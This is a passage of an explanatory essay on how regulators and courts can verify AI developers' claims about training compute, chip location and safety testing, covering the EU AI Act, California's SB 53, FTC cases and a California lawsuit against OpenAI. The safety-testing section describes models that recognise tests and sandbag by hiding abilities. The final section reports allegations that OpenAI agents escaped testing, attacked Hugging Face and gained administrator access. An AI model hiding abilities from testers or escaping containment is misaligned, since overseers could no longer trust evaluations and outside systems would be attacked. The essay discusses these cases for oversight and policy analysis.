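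An auditor can compare the two methods. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 19 trillion tokens takes about 8.0 × 10^24 operations, which matches Moyle's hardware estimate. If Moyle had listed only 12 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 25 per cent, and the auditor should ask what else the processors were used for.

The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The error in Moyle's utilisation falls within that margin, so an acceptable estimate can still be on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and 30 per cent is two standard deviations. If the reported total is 8.0 × 10^24, the true total has a 95 per cent chance of being below the threshold. At a reported total of 9.2 × 10^24, that chance falls to 72 per cent, which would satisfy the preponderance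 standard but not clear and convincing evidence if that means 75 per cent.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and generating *synthetic data* (training examples written by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing used for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs it uses for distillation.

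Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such exclusions let developers move work into exempt categories. They would count discarded versions and parent models, but exempt open resources that others provide for free and work done only to reduce risks to society. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training a more powerful model that DeepSeek used for distillation.

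Suppose Moyle's 8.0 × 10^24 operations cover only its main run. The table applies both sets of rules to the whole project.

| Moyle's work | Operations (× 10^24) | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded examples | 0.8 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.4 | Counts | Counts |
| Parent model used for distillation | 3.0 | Exempt | Counts |
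| Abandoned run | 1.2 | Probably exempt, unless Moyle reused its weights | Counts |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Total** | | **9.2** | **13.4** |

Moyle's claim is true under the Commission's rules and false under the stricter ones, so Moyle has to specify which rules it used. Both totals are far below the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 applies (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

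The stricter rules are harder to exploit, but they require developers to decide which model each research project belongs to. Casper and colleagues concede that some grey areas are inevitable. They want developers to list and justify every exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. Such a report would be useful under either set of rules, because auditors cannot question an exemption that the developer never listed.

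### Why "under the threshold" is a negative claim

Moyle can use its logs to show that it performed at least 9.2 × 10^24 operations, but not that it performed no more. To prove that it did not exceed the threshold, it would also have to rule out other work, such as fine-tuning on rented processors in Norway or a partner generating synthetic data. Records of enough work would be sufficient to prove that Moyle exceeded the threshold.

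### What European law presumes

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. The presumption does not cover the amount of computation itself, so if Moyle reports 9.2 × 10^24 operations and the Commission suspects 11 × 10^24, Article 51 does not require Moyle to prove its figure.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer of a model above the threshold to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. With the notification, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" to demonstrate that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently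 substantiated and the developer has not demonstrated this. It may also designate a model that the developer failed to report as one with systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, a developer can rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities only with arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". It could submit actual or forecast test results showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has risks to manage. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and the Commission can reverse a favourable decision based on misleading information. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

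The Commission says the developer has the burden of "adducing evidence", which sounds like a burden of production. But the developer also loses if it fails to demonstrate its case, so in practice it seems to have the burden of persuasion too. The presumption is therefore stronger than the one in *Burdine*, which disappeared once the employer produced evidence of a lawful reason.

For a model just over the threshold, arguing about capabilities may be easier than arguing about computing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Many of these models would be well behind the best models, which is the comparison that matters for high-impact capabilities.

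### Accounting for every processor

*Compute accounting* compares the work a data centre reports with the work its processors could have done. Suppose Moyle's Irish data centre has 4,000 processors and the project lasts 3,000 hours, so the centre can supply 12 million processor-hours. Moyle's work, including the exempt items, takes 9.5 million at 40 per cent utilisation. Other customers use 1.7 million, and repairs and idle time take up 0.5 million, which leaves 0.3 million unexplained.

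If Moyle had secretly used all the unexplained hours for training at 40 per cent utilisation, this would have added about 0.4 × 10^24 operations. The total under the Commission's rules would rise from 9.2 to 9.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold. To cross it, Moyle would have needed 75 per cent utilisation in those hours, which is implausibly high for a large training run. The accounts therefore support the claim that Moyle did not cross the threshold at this data centre, even though some hours remain unexplained.

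The labels also have to be right. If Moyle had disguised its own training as work for customers, those 1.7 million hours could have included another 2.4 × 10^24 training operations. It could also have described part of its main run as an abandoned experiment. An auditor can check the labels by asking the customers to confirm their jobs and rerunning a random sample of the reported work.

Even a perfect account of one data centre does not show what computing Moyle did at others. Moyle's bank records and the major cloud companies' customer records could reveal processors it rented, but not processors a partner lent it for free.

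### Receipts from the hardware

Processors could also keep signed records of their own work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor would sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key. The enclosure would erase the key if someone tried to open it.

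The devices could combine their statements into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained it. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips. That would be strong evidence for a negative claim about those chips, but Moyle could still have used ordinary chips elsewhere.

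So far this is only a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say several technical problems remain and early versions may have to compromise on security. Some of the components already exist. Nvidia sells chips with *confidential computing*, which encrypts data during processing and can confirm some facts about the hardware, though in April 2025 it did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips. A regulator could not require complete hardware receipts today, and even after new chips can issue them, developers will be able to train on older chips for years.

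### Checking location by signal delay

A chip's location is easier to check than the computing it does. A *landmark*, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the round trip takes.

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five travelling each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The real distance is usually shorter because cables bend and equipment adds delay. (A signal sent mostly by radio could travel about half as far again in the same time.)

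A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Dublin does not show that Moyle's chips are in Ireland, because London, Paris and Amsterdam are also within the 1,000 km limit. A 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in Cork would limit the distance to 200 km, which leaves only Ireland and the sea. Regulators can also combine measurements from several landmarks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best.

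A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a congested network could also cause the delay. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If Moyle could copy the key out of the chip, a decoy in Cork could reply for a chip in another country.

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip was at the time of the check, not where it was last March, what job it ran or who controlled it. To support the claim that Moyle trained in Ireland, an inspector would need repeated checks during the training run and logs that link those chips to the model.

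### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A legal claim can depend on where a model was trained. In January 2023, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the High Court in London for copying its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Copyright law is territorial, so Getty's claim about training could succeed under British law only if the copying took place in the United Kingdom.

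Stability said that the training had taken place on computers abroad. In December 2023, the judge, Joanna Smith, refused to dismiss Getty's claim before trial, partly because the exchange of documents might produce more evidence. Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025, accepting that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. In its judgment that November, the court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, though Getty won a small part of its trade mark case.

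Getty had the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence was enough to defeat its claim about training. If Stability had been required to prove that no training took place in the United Kingdom, it would have had to rule out every computer there. The location of Stability's office was little help to either side, since engineers in London can run a training job on machines in Virginia.

### American chip-location rules and tools

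The United States wants to know where advanced AI chips are because it restricts their export to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows for inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. Company statements would not verify where the chips are. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill.

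The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

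Nvidia already has a suitable tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 processors and uses signal delays and other data from servers to assess where the processors are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it gave no start date.

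Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining signal checks with physical inspections. They conclude that the government could introduce such a system at a feasible but significant cost, and that it would generate leads for investigators, but they warn that its weaknesses have received too little attention. They want a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's tool lacks that independence because Nvidia sold the chips and also runs the check.

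Tracking chips does not stop a Chinese company from renting them abroad. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that a new American rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If the points are the same as in earlier American chip rules, the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Enforcing this rule requires customer records as well as location checks.

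### DeepSeek's chips and levels of confidence

A dispute over DeepSeek shows how hard it is to establish which chips a developer used. The company reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the original American export rules. In June 2025, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, which the United States had banned from export to China. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

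DeepSeek's computing figures cannot show whether it trained the model on H800s or H100s. It reported about 2.8 million processor-hours, and the model's size and data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the chips ran at roughly a third of the top speed in Moyle's example. That speed is plausible, but it fits either chip, because the H800 performs this kind of arithmetic as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in its slower connections to other chips. The official's allegation does not settle the question either, because a company can own banned chips without having used them to train a particular model.

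If intelligence agencies assessed the allegation, they would have to report both how probable it is and how confident they are in that judgement. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. A *confidence level* describes how good the basis for the judgement is. High confidence generally means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means credible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means scant or questionable information.

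High confidence is different from high probability. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. Taken as a probability, that judgment would meet the preponderance standard, but the agency was warning that its evidence was weak and that new information could easily change its view. Confidence in this sense is close to what legal scholars call the weight of evidence.

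The official who accused DeepSeek gave neither a probability nor a confidence level in the published remarks. Suppose an agency judged it likely, with low confidence, that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s. That would be a good reason to investigate the company's suppliers but a poor basis for a penalty, especially if the evidence was secret and DeepSeek could not challenge it.

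## Claims about safety testing

Moyle says that it tested version 4 of its model in March, that the model gave no useful help with biological weapons, and that the model is therefore safe to release. The first two are claims of historical fact, like a claim about the size of a training run. The third is an inference from them, and it can be wrong even if Moyle reported everything accurately.

Moyle can prove fairly easily that a test took place if it kept its records. If it has no records of such an important test, that counts heavily against its claim. The records should include a hash of the version tested, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a genuine test may have been run on a version that no customer ever used.

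Outsiders can check the result by grading the answers again or repeating the test. Models choose their words partly at random, so a repeat will rarely produce the same answers. Suppose Moyle reports that none of 300 answers was useful, and an inspector who asks the same 300 questions gets two useful ones. If nothing had changed between the two rounds, each useful answer was equally likely to turn up in either, so both would fall in the inspector's round a quarter of the time, which is too often to justify accusing Moyle. If the inspector got six useful answers, the chance would be only 1 in 64, and Moyle should have to explain the difference. Its graders may have been more lenient towards the model, or it may have tested another version. The regulator also needs to see any unfavourable results, as with drug trials.

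### From a test result to a claim of safety

A test reveals only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called *elicitation*. Testers can rephrase a question that the model refuses, split a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps, give the model a search engine, or train it further on a few good answers. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the enhancements they studied improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually for a small fraction of the cost of training. Elicitation is especially important for Moyle, which wants to publish its weights. Anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing, so a test in which the model refused every question would be poor evidence of safety.

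Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that version 4 could help an attacker. If it could, specialists testing it for months would discover this 90 per cent of the time, and a tester with one afternoon would discover it 30 per cent of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent if the specialists find nothing, but only to about 15 per cent if the afternoon tester finds nothing. Moyle could truthfully say "we tested the model and found no useful answers" in both cases, but only the specialists' work would make the regulator more than 90 per cent sure that the model is safe.

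Testers can also miss rare answers. If one answer in 1,000 is useful to an attacker, a test of 300 questions will produce no useful answers about 74 per cent of the time. People who asked the published model 10,000 such questions would get about ten useful answers.

A model may also behave differently when it is tested, which is a harder problem. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one 83 per cent of the time. Current models are more capable. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave better than it would for a customer.

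If there is a 25 per cent chance that a dangerous version 4 would hide its ability, the specialists' detection rate falls from 90 to 67.5 per cent, and the risk that the model is dangerous even though they found nothing rises from about 2 to 7.5 per cent. More questions of the same kind would not help much, since the model could hide its ability every time, so the testers need another method. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless a prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good demonstrations often restored those abilities. This is encouraging, but the method might work less well on a model that had learned to hide its abilities on its own.

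Evidence that a model is safe has to include evidence about the testing itself: how long the testers worked, what they knew, whether they had the weights, and how they tried to detect sandbagging. Moyle could make a narrower claim, such as "three virologists spent 400 hours on version 4, with permission to retrain it, and got no useful answers". It could prove that from its records, and the regulator could decide how much this shows about the model's safety.

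### A reasonable basis for advertising

American advertising law already requires advertisers to have a *reasonable basis* for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced this rule in a 1972 case against Pfizer. Pfizer had advertised that its sunburn treatment, Un-Burn, anaesthetised nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint but kept the rule.

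The FTC uses the *Pfizer factors* to decide how much evidence an advertiser should have had for a claim. The current factors are the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The consequences and benefits play a similar role to A and R in the formula A / (A + R), but the factors don't determine how sure a judge must be. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the company must have that level of proof.

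Most of the factors favour demanding strong proof for Moyle's claim about biological weapons. A false claim could be disastrous, customers cannot check it, and even months of expert testing cost little compared with training a large model. But experts do not yet agree on how much testing is enough, so the last factor gives weaker support.

Under the rule, a regulator can punish Moyle for a safety claim without proving that the model is unsafe. It only has to prove that Moyle had too little evidence when it made the claim, so Moyle could break the rule even if the claim later turned out to be true. In court, the advertiser generally has to identify the evidence it relied on (the burden of production), and the FTC then has to prove that this evidence was inadequate (the burden of persuasion).

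The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in an order against Workado, finalized in August 2025. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was right only 53 per cent of the time on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The company also said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing. The order forbids Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

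Another order that became final in 2025, against IntelliVision, involved a clearer training claim. The company said it had trained its face-recognition software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images. Under the order, IntelliVision can make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it has competent and reliable testing, and it must document the dates, methods, images and results of that testing, including anything that calls the results into question. A legislature could require much of the same documentation for safety tests.

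Both companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations. The rule covers only commercial claims that matter to customers. That would probably include the word "safe" on Moyle's sales page, but it might not include a technical paper, and it does not include confidential answers to a regulator.

### False statements under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses safety claims. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

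SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A risk is catastrophic if, roughly, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The prohibition could therefore cover a false claim about tests for biological weapons, but not one about book licences.

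An exception covers statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Moyle trains a much larger successor and announces that it tested the model in June, but its engineers had loaded an older version by mistake. Moyle made the statement in good faith, but whether it was reasonable might depend on whether anyone compared the hash of the tested model with that of the released one.

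Courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies, as employers must under the overtime law in *E.M.D. Sales*. If California courts do the same here, a developer will have to show that it had good reason to believe its statement. That is close to the FTC's reasonable basis standard, except that the attorney general must first prove that the statement was false or misleading. An unsupported claim that nobody can disprove might therefore not violate SB 53, unless the court found it misleading because it implied that there was evidence.

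Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers, but the penalties apply only to large ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum penalty for misleading answers would be at least €15 million. A developer that expected to earn several million dollars by releasing a model a month early might find the California penalty affordable, particularly since it might never be caught.

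SB 53 does not require an audit, though an earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030. A developer has to disclose how it uses outside evaluators, but it can comply by truthfully saying it used none.

SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Legislators may lock in policies that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that government bodies can check what they say.

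This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but SB 53 provides for trust in much more detail than for verification. It gives officials no general right to inspect a model or repeat a test. They receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, which still rely on the developer's word. The best independent source may be the developer's own employees, who may know, for example, that a test never took place. SB 53 protects them if they report serious dangers or breaches of the law.

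Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also expect that many governments, before allowing a model's release, will want confidence that its developers have tested it properly. Some of the group have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic and California's emergency services office.

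### New York and Illinois

Like California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the New York and California laws as minor but meaningful. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The RAISE Act also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

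Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026) wrote that month in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction had such a requirement. The audits are annual and cover frontier models, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* before the bill became law.

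An audit of safety practices can check whether a company follows its own framework, and whether a test took place and gave the reported result. It need not include any opinion on whether the model is safe, though customers could easily think it does. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, predicts that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms, but a clean financial audit does not mean that a company is a good investment.

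Timing is another weakness. If major models come out every few months, an annual audit will often cover a model after customers have started using it. A late audit may still deter false claims, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to permit the model's release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. KPMG warns that federal action could challenge or override some state laws, but suggests that the states' requirements might become a de facto national standard if Congress passes nothing. A developer that sells in every state would probably find it easiest to commission the Illinois audit and use it everywhere.

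### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU has stronger tools for checking a claim than these states. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can request documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. If these don't establish whether the company has complied, or if the office needs to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Such an evaluation could amount to verification, because the office would no longer be relying on the developer's account of its tests.

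The European Commission's enforcement powers over AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the Commission can restrict a model's availability and can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information. The penalty for withholding a test record can therefore be as high as the penalty for lying about it, so a company that has been asked for its records has much less to gain by staying silent.

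Mätzler reports that the August requests included extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk, covering their duties under Article 55 of the Act. That article requires them to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If Moyle were subject to Article 55, having no record of such tests would itself be a breach.

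The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply, partly defines a good test. It calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do, and for steps to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. A regulator could use these criteria to judge whether a result supports a claim of safety. The criteria will need regular revision, since state-of-the-art methods may become inadequate within months.

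Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These channels are useful because a customer may discover that a model does something its maker's tests supposedly ruled out. The office could then investigate that behavior, though one such discovery would not show that the maker lied about its tests.

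On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for investigating certain AI *systems*, such as a chatbot whose operator also built the underlying model, or AI features inside very large online platforms. The rules do not cover general-purpose models as such. They deal with access to the evidence, business secrets and time limits, according to Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. These topics do not include how sure the Commission must be before it imposes a fine, so the courts' competition cases remain the best guide.

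Under the draft, companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This would protect other companies' secrets, but it could make technical evidence harder to answer. If a test log in the file showed a suspicious pattern, the engineers who ran the test would be the most likely to recognise an innocent cause, but they could not read the file.

The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the period began in January 2027 and the Commission took one of those steps in January 2031, it could impose a fine until January 2036. A developer that deleted its test records after two or three years might be unable to defend a true claim. If the Commission applied similar time limits to models, it should also tell developers how long to keep their records.

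### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the conditions under which it tested experimental models. According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted news report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

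The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls several assurances misleading. The table lists the main ones and evidence that could help settle each dispute.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Alerts and staff messages from those weeks |
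| It monitored its models robustly | It did not follow its own internal policies | Monitoring logs, compared with the policies in force |
| It tested models in secure, closed environments | Agents reached the internet, and some gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | Network logs and earlier reports of weaknesses |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI also said that since the attack it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). None of this shows whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate, though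 it may give a judge good reason to be lenient.

Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. To show that an assurance was deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove that it was likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statement and lost money. The standard of proof is preponderance of the evidence, which is usual for civil penalties.

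Much will depend on how specific the statements were. Courts often treat vague boasts as opinions that no reasonable person would take literally, so "appropriate safeguards" may be too vague to be proven false. "Constant oversight" is easier to test. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack only when the victim told it. If true, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

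The figure of 80 incidents is weaker evidence than it appears. It might even support OpenAI's claim of robust monitoring if the company ran 100,000 tests and its monitors stopped all 80 incidents within minutes, but it would undermine that claim if outsiders discovered most of them. The state therefore needs to know how many tests OpenAI ran, and who noticed each incident and when.

The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Some redactions could be legitimate, since a detailed account of an attack might help someone repeat it, but investigators can keep such details confidential. In the lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order disclosure.

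The complaint also overlaps with SB 53. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, but the complaint's title page cites only the older laws. SB 53 could still be relevant because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

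Bonta seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI could owe much more than under SB 53 if the court counted every published copy of an assurance separately, but it would owe a trivial amount if the court counted only a few distinct statements.

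To win the public nuisance claim, the state would have to prove that OpenAI's testing substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares, such as the safe use of computer networks. It could win even if every assurance OpenAI gave was literally true. A judge could then order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.
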